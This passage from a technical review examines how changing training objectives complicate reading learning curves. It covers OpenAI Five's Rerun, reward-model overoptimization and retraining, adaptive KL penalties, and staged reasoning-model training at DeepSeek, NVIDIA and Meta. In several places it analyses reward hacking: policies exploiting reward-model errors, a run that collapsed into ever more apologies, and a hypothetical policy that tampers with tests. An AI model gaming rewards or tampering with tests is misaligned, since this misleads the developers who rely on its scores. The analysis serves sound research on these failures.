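| Team spirit | 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.8, from day 13 |
| Horizon | 60 to 840 seconds | 180 to 360 seconds, from day 20 |
| Bonus for varied actions | 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.001, from day 33 |
| Learning rate | Varied between 0.00005 and 0.000001 | 0.00005 to 0.000005, from day 42 |

Berner and colleagues don't date the original run's values, but they mention that team spirit had already reached 1 when they added Divine Rapier on November 28, 2018. The schedule OpenAI (2018) published in June, which raised team spirit from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ from 0.998 to 0.9997, belongs to an earlier run.

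The horizon is the only part of the objective that OpenAI tested separately on a skilled agent. It continued training copies of an agent trained at a horizon of 180 seconds, each at a different horizon, including the original 180. Copies with longer horizons won more often against the starting agent, with diminishing returns at the longest horizons, 6 to 12 minutes. The comparison shows that a longer horizon improved play, but not which habits changed as a result.

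### Rerun

Rerun started from random weights on May 18, 2019, with the final game version and the full-size network. Its objective still changed during training, as the table shows, but the run's four changes followed a simplified schedule based on what the developers had learned. Berner and colleagues give its end date as June 12 in one place and July 12 in another. The later date must be right, since they changed the learning rate on day 42 and say the run took two months.

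Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation for its weight updates, about a fifth of the 770 the original agent had used by the time it beat the world champions, OG. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second.) Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the developers stopped it.

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Four small runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points on the team's skill scale, where an 8.3-point lead corresponds to an 80% win rate. But those runs covered only early training, and the team did only one full-size run of each kind.

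The difference of 620 petaflop/s-days is a rough estimate of the extra computation the detours required, because part of the difference has other causes. The original run often used larger batches than Rerun, up to three times the size, and in the team's tests larger batches did not speed up learning enough to offset the added computation. The win rate may also overstate Rerun's advantage, because Rerun had trained on the final game version throughout, while the original agent had trained on it for less than three weeks.

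The developers could not have skipped the intermediate changes, because making them led to the final settings. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training after each of about twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they acknowledge that they would then have made fewer changes. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning (2022)* classifies surgery as an ad hoc way of reusing a trained model.

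### Causes that Rerun can't separate

Berner and colleagues describe OpenAI Five's style of play changing during the run as the agents improved. Early versions sought large group fights and had trouble recovering if they fell behind. Later versions concentrated gold on their strongest heroes and avoided fights when they were losing.

But the objective had changed too. In the early games, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that these couriers kept bringing healing items, which let heroes attack without pausing and led to the system's high-pressure style. The developers switched to a single, vulnerable courier in August 2018. They also raised team spirit, which removed a hero's reason to prefer its own gold to a teammate's, and lengthened the horizon, which made patience more worthwhile. Any of these changes,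 or further practice, could have contributed to the later style.

Rerun never had the extra couriers. If its early versions had also favored constant attack, the couriers would be a less convincing explanation for that style. But the published comparison is mostly about skill, and any difference in style could also be due to the longer horizon and larger network that Rerun began with.

The order of changes can matter, as the item Divine Rapier shows. The item is powerful, but a hero who dies drops it, and an enemy can pick it up. It caused no visible trouble in the original run. When the developers trained from scratch with every item available, the agents' skill fell as they began to use Divine Rapier. In a repeat with the item banned, their skill kept rising. Berner and colleagues suggest that the item made rewards too variable for the network to predict, and that the original run avoided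 this because team spirit was already 1. They didn't test this explanation, for instance by introducing the item late in a second run at two levels of team spirit.

### Why the original run stalled

The original agent stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun reached, possibly because the many changes did lasting damage. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained image classifiers on altered data for 1,000 passes and then on normal data for 1,500. These classifiers fit the training images almost as well as classifiers trained only on normal data, but did worse on new images. Igl and colleagues think that a network keeps reusing features it learned earlier if they are fairly useful, even when better ones are available. Features that were nearly useless for the new data did little harm. Features learned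 from an older version of Dota 2 would presumably be the fairly useful kind.

Long training alone could also be responsible. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation and regularly tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. All of the models eventually got worse at this, the larger ones later. Such a loss also occurred when the mix of languages stayed constant. OpenAI Five, with 159 million parameters, was a different kind of network learning a different kind of task, so the result only makes the explanation plausible. The original run had both more changes and far more training than Rerun, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of the changes from that of long training.

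A later method could have helped test whether the agent had lost some of its ability to learn. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) take a saved copy of a stalled agent, freeze its last layers, and add two identical sets of new ones, one trainable and one frozen. The agent's output becomes the old layers' output plus the trainable set's output minus the new frozen set's. The new sets cancel at first, so behavior doesn't change, much as in an exact surgery. If the copy then improves faster than the original, the network had probably lost some of that ability. On the Atari game Phoenix, the injection doubled the final score. On Assault it made no difference, because there the problem was that the agent hadn't discovered it now needed a different action.

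### Reading the skill curve

Berner and colleagues plot the original run's skill against computation, and the curve rises almost throughout. The ratings come from games against a fixed set of reference agents, all played on the final version of Dota 2. This makes the ratings comparable but puts early checkpoints at a disadvantage, because they had trained on other versions. A checkpoint from November 2018, for example, had never controlled buyback. The curve bends upward at around 600 petaflop/s-days, about when the developers introduced buyback and version 7.20. Berner and colleagues believe that the mismatch between the training and test versions contributed to the bend. Part of the rise therefore reflects the training game becoming more like the test game.

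The horizontal axis is also a choice. OpenAI Five lost two games to professionals at The International, the game's annual championship, in August 2018. How far through its training it was by then, relative to the match against OG, depends on the unit:

| Unit | Share completed by The International |
|---|---|
| Iterations | About 40% |
| Simulated playing time | 22% |
| Calendar time | 19% |
| Computation | About 13% |

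The shares differ so much mainly because the later network was over three times as large and the batches grew. A change made in August 2018 appears near the middle of a curve plotted against iterations but near the start of one plotted against computation.

After the victory over OG, OpenAI attributed the agent's improvement since The International to eight times more training computation. It reported that the new version beat the old one in 99.9% of games, and acknowledged in a footnote that playing on the current game version favored the new one. Rerun makes the explanation doubtful. The final agent used roughly 800 petaflop/s-days, so the version that lost at The International used about 100. Rerun used 150, only about one and a half times as much, and beat the agent that had defeated the world champions. Most of the extra computation was unnecessary when the final game, network and settings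 were in place from the start.

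## Reward models and KL penalties that change during training

No rule can determine whether an answer is helpful, so developers of chat models train a reward model to predict people's judgments and use its predictions as the reward. The reward model is reliable only for outputs like the ones people have judged, but training moves the policy toward different outputs. Developers can retrain the reward model, limit how far the policy moves, or use the reward model for only a few hundred steps, and each of these can change the objective during a run.

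### How a reward model goes wrong

To collect training data, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A}}$$

A one-point lead in reward-model score over another answer corresponds to being preferred 73% of the time, and a two-point lead to 88%. The answers being compared usually come from an earlier version of the policy.

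The policy can exploit any error in the reward model's scores. Some answers score too high by chance, and training makes them more likely along with the good ones. If the noise is well behaved, the policy just improves less than predicted. The problem is worse when the policy's answers stop resembling the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in the comparisons people judged, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra text stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a run in which the reward model had learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologized more and more, and the run collapsed.

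In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their comparison data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The gap may understate how inflated the training scores were, because both reward models could make the same mistakes.

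### Retraining the reward model

The obvious remedy is to collect human labels on the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this within a single run in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarize text and retrained the reward model 19 times as the labels came in. They scheduled three quarters of the additional labels for the first half of the run, so about three quarters of the retraining happened then too.

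On one of two summarization datasets, retraining the reward model during the run produced a policy that people preferred 71% of the time over one trained with a fixed reward model. Retraining made no difference on simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful style.

A rising reward curve from such a run is hard to interpret because up to 20 reward models produced the scores. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled each reward model to have the same mean and variance on the original language model's outputs. This keeps the scale steady, but the same summary can still get a different score after each retraining.

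Anthropic's 2022 work is the best-known early example of regular retraining. About once a week, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policies, added the results to the older data, and trained new reward models. They called this "online" training, but they trained a new policy in each round instead of continuing to train the old one. Each run therefore used one fixed reward model, and the objective changed only between runs.

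They also compared two policies that differed only in the data used to train their reward models. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers mostly from early models. The other learned from the same number, divided equally among early models, models whose best answers a reward model had selected, and the newest policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data, so fresh comparisons help even when the total number of comparisons stays the same. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy's reward model changes partway through training.

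Newer reward models have to compare better answers, whose differences are harder to judge. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between early models' answers but only 67% of comparisons between the newest policies' answers.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Developers can also use the KL penalty to keep the policy near outputs that the reward model can score. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty weight $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and let a controller adjust the weight:

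$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the current KL divergence from the reference policy, in nats (units based on natural logarithms). If the target is 8 nats, a divergence of 8.8 nats is 10% above it, so $e_t = 0.1$ and the weight rises by 1%. A divergence of 12 nats is 50% above the target, but the clip limits $e_t$ to 0.2 and the rise to 2%, so doubling the weight takes at least 35 adjustments. Below the target, the weight falls in the same way.

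When a controller adjusts the KL penalty to keep a policy near a target divergence, equal numbers of steps can change the divergence by very different amounts. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If a policy follows this pattern and reaches its 8-nat target at step 500, the divergence rises by 2 nats in the first 250 steps and 6 in the next 250. If the controller then holds the policy at the target, steps 500 to 1,000 add nothing to the divergence, although the weights and the behavior may still be changing.

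The controller brings runs with different seeds to similar distances, but the penalty weight follows a different path in each run, so their objectives differ. A fixed weight gives every run the same objective, though the runs may end at different distances.

Adjusting the KL penalty during training can also reverse a trend in the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run with an adaptive controller in which the reward began to fall partway through because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. Neither the tasks nor the reward model had changed, but someone comparing checkpoints from before and after the peak could easily have blamed one of them.

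Even without a controller, the number of training steps is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that the KL divergence rose from 0.013 to 0.084 in a run on grade-school mathematics problems, but reached only 0.003 in a run on competition problems. In four runs with a lower learning rate, it was still about 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps. Those policies had hardly changed, so their results provide little evidence of what they would have learned from the objective.

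### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then trained policies against each proxy, with no KL penalty in most runs, and scored the answers with the gold model along the way. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

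$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

$R(d)$ is the average gold score, set to zero for the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$. They use the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when changes are small. The constant $\alpha$ determines how much the gold score gains from moving, and $\beta$ how quickly the gains shrink and become losses. (This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the penalty weight.)

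Setting the derivative, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, to zero gives the peak:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, values chosen for illustration, the peak is at $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, or about 20 nats:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.67 |
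| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

At 148 nats, the policy is no better than when it started, although the proxy's score may have risen throughout training. A checkpoint at 4 nats and one at about 57 nats have the same gold score, but further training would improve the first and harm the second. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

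Each curve applies to one fixed reward model, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on that model's size and training data. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$. If $\beta$ falls from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example, the peak moves from 20 nats to 106 nats, and its height rises from 0.90 to 1.55.

Suppose developers replace the weaker proxy with the stronger one when the policy is at 20 nats. Another step under the old proxy would have lowered the gold score, whereas a step under the new one will probably raise it. But the new curve doesn't give the policy's position either, because it describes policies that trained against the stronger proxy from the start. This policy trained against the weaker proxy for its first 20 nats and may have learned to exploit that proxy's errors.

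### What repeated retraining achieves

Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this situation under two assumptions: $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same for every new reward model, and the distances add up. If each of $k$ reward models covers a distance of $d/k$, the total is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

This multiplies both the distance at the peak and the peak's height by $k$. In the example, four reward models would move the peak from 20 nats to 321 and raise its height from 0.90 to 3.6. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail if the stretches became too short, and called for tests of both assumptions.

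In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) test how well this works in practice. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons, trained a reward model and trained a policy for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model again stood in for people. Most of their results come from eight random seeds.

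Retraining helped, though by less than the formula suggests. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. The gains leveled off after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained.

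The most reliable way to start each round was to discard the trained policy and begin again from the original one. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the original, with comparisons combined in the same way, improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety in the continued policy's outputs, which left little for training to select from.

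The failed variant most closely resembles a single long run whose reward model changes partway through. It also best matches the assumption that distances add up. However, the result comes from small models, and Ziegler and colleagues successfully continued a single policy. They retrained much more often and used a penalty to keep the policy close to the original, so it may never have drifted far enough to need correcting.

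Retraining can also make a reward model's errors worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy's outputs determine what the next reward model learns from. Standard training nevertheless updates the policy as though the reward model were fixed. In their analysis, the policy can drift toward low-quality outputs that score well, and retraining on those outputs reinforces the error. They call this "alignment collapse". In their small-scale tests, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. They prevented it by penalizing the policy for how its outputs would shift the reward model, and tested this on a language model with a billion parameters. Wolf and colleagues saw reward models improve from round to round, but their most reliable method kept all the old comparisons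 and reset the policy, both of which should weaken the feedback loop.

More data also lets the policy move further before it overoptimizes, but perhaps not by much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the useful KL divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would add only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. The limit implies that quality grows with the square root of that logarithm, which fitted the paper's experiments well ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%). However, those experiments selected or reweighted the original model's answers instead of using reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so the 2.3 nats can't be applied directly to a reinforcement-learning run.

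*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes an extreme form of retraining, in which the reward model adapts continually to the policy's internal activity. This could stop the policy from exploiting one fixed error, but each checkpoint would have trained under a slightly different reward.

### DeepSeek-R1's final 400 steps

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided much of this problem by using its reward models only briefly. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the last reinforcement-learning stage of its reasoning model lasted 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, the model worked on reasoning problems, such as mathematics and programming, whose answers a program could check. Only the final 400 included general instructions and preference-based rewards. According to the updated paper, more steps with the preference reward might lead to reward hacking.

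As evidence, DeepSeek shows a run in which its helpfulness reward model's score rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. Reward hacking could explain this, but training on general instructions might also have displaced some programming skill even with a perfect reward. To distinguish these explanations, DeepSeek would have needed a second run with the same instructions and a more reliable grader.

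At step 1,300, both the task distribution and the reward function changed. Tasks about helpfulness and harmlessness were added, which reduced the share of reasoning problems. One new reward model scored the helpfulness of the final answer, and another scored the safety of the whole response, including the reasoning. A comparison between step 1,300 and step 1,700 would measure the combined effect of these changes and 400 more steps of training, so a difference in how the model talks to users could come from any of them.

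The published results don't allow even that comparison, because they include no checkpoint from step 1,300. They do include scores from before and after the whole stage, and from before and after an earlier stage that used only checkable tasks:

| Benchmark | Earlier stage, checkable tasks only | Last stage, preference rewards in final 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
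| ArenaHard (preference) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1534 → 1687 | 1746 → 2029 |

The earlier stage changed the preference scores little, so most of the later gain of 25.5 points on AlpacaEval probably came from the final 400 steps. This is uncertain because the two stages started from different models. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points over the last stage, but the preference rewards may still have hurt programming, since the rating could have peaked at step 1,300 and then fallen.

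DeepSeek built the data for its helpfulness reward model by having another of its language models compare answers, using the ArenaHard prompt format. The preference benchmarks, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, also use a language model as the judge. Some of the gain on them may therefore reflect answers that appeal to such judges rather than ones people find more helpful. The model did rank highly in Chatbot Arena, where people vote, but DeepSeek gives no Arena ranking for the checkpoint from before the stage.

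### KL distance as a replacement for step count

Because steps vary so much in effect, a developer might prefer to plot behavior against KL distance from the initial policy. This works fairly well within a run that has one reward model and one training method. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They caution that this result may depend on other settings. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters also peaked at almost the same KL divergence. KL distance can therefore correct for differences in learning rate or penalty weight that step counts don't reflect.

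Measuring how far policies have moved from the initial policy can rule out a simple explanation for differences between objectives. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies with several kinds of reward and checked this distance for each. The distances were similar, so the differences in results weren't due to some policies having changed more than others.

Equal KL divergences can correspond to very different changes in behavior. Suppose a policy tampers with tests in 0.1% of attempts at first and in 5% later. That change alone can add as little as 0.15 nats, which would be too small to notice in a run that moves 20 nats in total. Conversely, a policy can change its style enough to produce a large KL divergence without gaining or losing any reward. Gao and colleagues give both reasons for not using KL divergence to compare different training methods.

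The measured distance also depends on the prompts. If the policy has moved 2 nats on chat prompts and 20 on programming problems, an even mix gives an average of 11, and a mix with 80% programming gives 16.4. A change in the environment mix would then look like a change in the policy. Measuring every checkpoint on the same held-out prompts prevents this.

Replacing the reference policy causes a different problem: each replacement resets the measured distance to zero, so the log no longer shows how far the policy has moved in total. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps in an earlier stage of training DeepSeek-R1, and NVIDIA also reset it in a long run of its own. DeepSeek explains that a policy can move far from its original reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

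Suppose the divergence reaches 5 nats in each of four stretches between replacements of the reference policy. If the policy kept moving in the same direction, its total distance from the start is $4\sqrt{5} \approx 8.9$, or 80 nats. If each stretch was at right angles to the others, the total is 20 nats, and if the later stretches undid the earlier ones, it could be zero. These figures treat the square root of KL divergence as an ordinary distance, which is accurate only for small changes. The logged divergence would have the same four peaks in all three cases. Developers can tell the cases apart by keeping the original policy and measuring divergence from it as well.

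That extra measurement doesn't undo the effect on training, because each replacement of the reference still loosens the penalty. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same effect in a method that trains directly on comparisons and uses each round's policy as the next round's reference, so the objective changes each round. If noisy labels have pushed the policy in the wrong direction, the next round starts from that policy.

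When developers replace the reward model, the KL divergence from the original policy stays accurate but no longer shows how much the policy has trained against the current reward. A policy that is 20 nats from the original when the reward model is replaced has moved 0 nats in response to the new one. Measuring from that checkpoint instead gives the distance moved since the change, but leaves out what the policy learned earlier, and that earlier learning made a large difference in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

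## Staged training of open reasoning models

The switch at step 1,300 of DeepSeek-R1's last stage is typical of training for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train these models in stages, each with new tasks, graders or length limits. Developers who release a model's weights often publish some of the training schedule too, so outsiders can check how closely changes in behavior follow changes in the objective.

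### NVIDIA's eight runs

*Scaling Up RL* describes one such schedule in unusual detail. NVIDIA started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The training data contained about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, all of which a program could score. At first, the policy made 16 attempts at each task, with a sampling temperature of 1.2 and a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$). The context window, which limits how much text the model can handle at once, was about 8,000 tokens (8K).

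The team split the training into eight consecutive runs. It monitored KL divergence, answer length, validation scores and entropy (a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are), and intervened when these metrics looked bad. Several interventions included a "hard reset", in which the team replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's running averages.

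| Run | What changed | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting settings, without instruction-following tasks | n/a | Answers got shorter, then longer as validation scores rose; scores became unstable and fell near the end |
| 2 | Hard reset | Falling scores | Scores rose again, while length stayed about the same |
| 3 | Instruction-following tasks added | None | Length eventually jumped, because the model repeated its answers and didn't stop |
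| 4–5 | Penalty for answers that don't end properly | The jump in length | Answers got slightly shorter; score gains leveled off |
| 6–7 | 32 attempts per task instead of 16; two hard resets | The plateau | Length and scores both rose |
| 8 | 16K window; back to 16 attempts | None | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger gains elsewhere |

NVIDIA plots entropy for all eight runs but doesn't describe in writing how it changed from one run to the next. In separate tests with plain GRPO, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. When entropy is low, the model's attempts at a task resemble one another, which leaves the algorithm little to compare. A KL penalty and a looser cap on how much an update can raise the probability of unlikely tokens both slowed the decline. The team also compared temperatures during Runs 1 and 7, and the high setting worked better both times.

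The effect of the first reset is easier to judge than that of the later changes. When NVIDIA extended Run 1 without a reset, the score on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply. Run 2 kept the same tasks, graders and window but started with a hard reset, and its scores improved. This comparison is close to a fork and suggests that the reset caused the difference. NVIDIA's explanation is that the KL penalty can come to dominate the objective and shrink the updates. But the reset cleared the optimizer's averages as well as replacing the reference, so the comparison can't show that the new reference was responsible.

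In Runs 6 and 7, the team doubled the number of attempts and also performed two resets, so either could have ended the plateau. NVIDIA researchers later tested the number of attempts more directly. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, took a model that had trained for 3,000 steps under a later version of the recipe and had stopped improving much. They continued training it in two ways, with 16 or 512 attempts per task, both in a 16K window:

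| Attempts per task | Added steps | Attempts sampled | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0 | n/a | n/a | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 | 535 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 | 191 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

The plateau therefore depended partly on the settings. The gains are small, though, and the 512-attempt version also used a quarter as many tasks per step and a learning rate about 2.8 times as high. Liu and colleagues report a highly significant difference across more than 10,000 test results, so the two checkpoints are unlikely to perform equally well. But this doesn't show that a second pair of training runs would differ in the same way.

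Run 8 of the original schedule has a different problem, because its validation score could have risen before the first update. NVIDIA used the same window for validation as for training, so both doubled from 8K, and answers that had been cut off could now finish. The final benchmark results avoid this problem because NVIDIA tested the starting and final models with the same 32K window.

The largest gain in those results was 54.8 points, on logic puzzles. Part of it came from learning the answer format. The starting model usually put its answers in a mathematical box instead of the tags that the puzzle prompts required, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. Raj and colleagues found a similar effect in their mathematics scores, but there the model had to learn to use the box.

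### Answer length and its limits

The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that answers from R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, grew steadily longer during training. DeepSeek attributes this to "intrinsic adaptation" and not to outside changes, which supports the common interpretation of longer answers as a sign that a model has learned to reason more deeply.

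DeepSeek raised the length limit during the run, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200 of 10,400. It reports that this made answer length and performance jump at that step. The growth in answer length before step 8,200 happened under a constant limit, so adaptation to the reward is a reasonable explanation for it, but the jump needs a different one. DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy every 400 steps, but this is unlikely to have caused the jump, because the nearest replacements would have been at steps 8,000 and 8,400.

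Part of a jump like this can occur without any learning. Suppose 80% of a policy's answers take 10,000 tokens and the other 20% would take 30,000 without a limit. Under a limit of 24,000, the average length is 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 24,000 = 12,800 tokens. If the limit rises to 32,000, the average immediately becomes 14,000 with no change to the weights. Accuracy can rise too, because the longest answers now reach a conclusion. Training then adds a slower effect, since long answers that used to fail can now earn reward.

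In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained NVIDIA models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on one domain after another. For the smaller models, the mathematics training had three stages, with answer limits of 24K, 32K and 40K tokens, to shorten answers before lengthening them. Before this training, between 30% and 50% of these models' answers were incomplete at the 24K limit because their reasoning ran too long. After around 100 steps, the share had fallen to about 15%.

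The team also changed how it treated overlong answers when it changed the length limit. In the 24K stage, it skipped them, so they had no direct effect on the update. In the 32K stage, it gave them a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem, of which three are correct, two are wrong and three run over the limit. If the overlong attempts score 0, each correct attempt gets a GRPO advantage of +1.29 and each of the other five gets −0.77. If the overlong attempts are left out of the calculation, each correct attempt gets +0.82, each wrong one gets −1.22 and the overlong ones get no advantage value.

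Wang and colleagues skipped overlong answers at first because so many attempts exceeded the limit. Scoring them all as failures would have made training unstable and discouraged long reasoning on hard problems, where the model may need it. Skipping them can still shorten answers, because only attempts that finish can earn reward. Shorter ways of reaching a correct answer therefore become more likely, much like the hitchhiking traits in the small experiments.

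An answer of 36,000 tokens therefore had no direct influence on training in the 24K stage, counted as a failure in the 32K stage, and could earn full reward in the 40K stage. Changes in answer length across these stages would partly reflect the changing rules. The same applies to any habit that lengthens answers, such as checking a result twice or trying a second method.

In the 40K stage, accuracy on the hardest problems from two years of the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 30% to 40%. Wang and colleagues tested with a 64K limit throughout, so the improvement can't come from a longer limit at test time. Accuracy on these problems had also levelled off in the 32K stage, which is some evidence that more training at 32K would have achieved less. Continuing to train a copy of the model at 32K would have shown whether this was true.

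Answer length doesn't always depend on the token limit. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, describes Light-R1, whose answers settled at about 9K tokens under a 24K limit. A limit has little influence when few answers reach it. The survey also covers DeepScaleR, whose developers raised the limit from 8K to 16K and then 24K, and performance improved each time. NVIDIA's Run 2 kept the limit at 8K, and its scores improved without longer answers. Longer answers can accompany better reasoning, but these cases suggest that neither reliably indicates the other.

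Agents show a similar pattern when developers limit how many actions they can take. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained a research agent in four stages and raised its interaction budget during training. After each increase, the agent at first used more tools and took longer on its tasks, and then its performance continued to improve. More frequent searching right after an increase is therefore weak evidence that the agent has become more thorough.

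### A length penalty that fades out

Meta took a more gradual approach with its Code World Model, which it trained on software engineering, contest programming and mathematics. The hard limit for the contest and mathematics tasks stayed at 64K tokens throughout. Early in training, answers rapidly grew longer without using the extra tokens efficiently. Meta therefore penalized long correct answers, phasing out the penalty over 10,000 steps.

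The penalty starts at a soft limit $\delta_t$ that rises in a straight line from 8K to 64K. In thousands of tokens, the soft limit at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = 8 + 56 \cdot \frac{t}{10{,}000} \quad \text{for } t \le 10{,}000$$

A correct answer of length $L$ earns the full reward of 1 up to the soft limit. Beyond it, the reward falls steadily and reaches −1 at the hard limit:

$$R_t = 1 - 2\,\frac{L-\delta_t}{64-\delta_t} \quad \text{for } \delta_t < L < 64$$

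A wrong answer earns −1 at any length. The reward for the same correct answer therefore depends on when the policy produces it:

| Length of correct answer | Step 0 | Step 2,500 | Step 5,000 | Step 7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22K | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 36K | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 50K | −0.5 | −0.33 | 0 | 1 |

At step 0, the reward strongly favors solving a problem in 8K tokens over solving it in 36K. By step 5,000, both solutions earn the same reward. If answers lengthen over this period, the model may be learning that hard problems need more reasoning, or it may be writing more only because the reward favors short answers less. Distinguishing these explanations would require forking the run and keeping the early soft limit in one copy.

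The reward curve is just as easy to misread. A policy that solves half its problems, always in 36K tokens, earns an average reward of −0.5 at step 0 and 0 at step 5,000, even if the policy hasn't changed. Plotting the share of correct answers, or scoring every checkpoint with the final version of the reward, avoids this mistake.

Meta introduced the penalty because of what it had seen, but once training started, the soft limit depended only on the step number. This is an advantage over NVIDIA's schedule, because the penalty could affect length but a sudden change in length couldn't affect the penalty.

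### Reweighting the mix in A.X K2

SK Telecom chose the data mix for the next stage of A.X K2's training based on weaknesses it found at intermediate checkpoints. The model has 688 billion parameters, far more than the others in this section except DeepSeek's. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, SK Telecom trained it on instruction following, human preferences and tool use together in every stage, and added safety in later stages.

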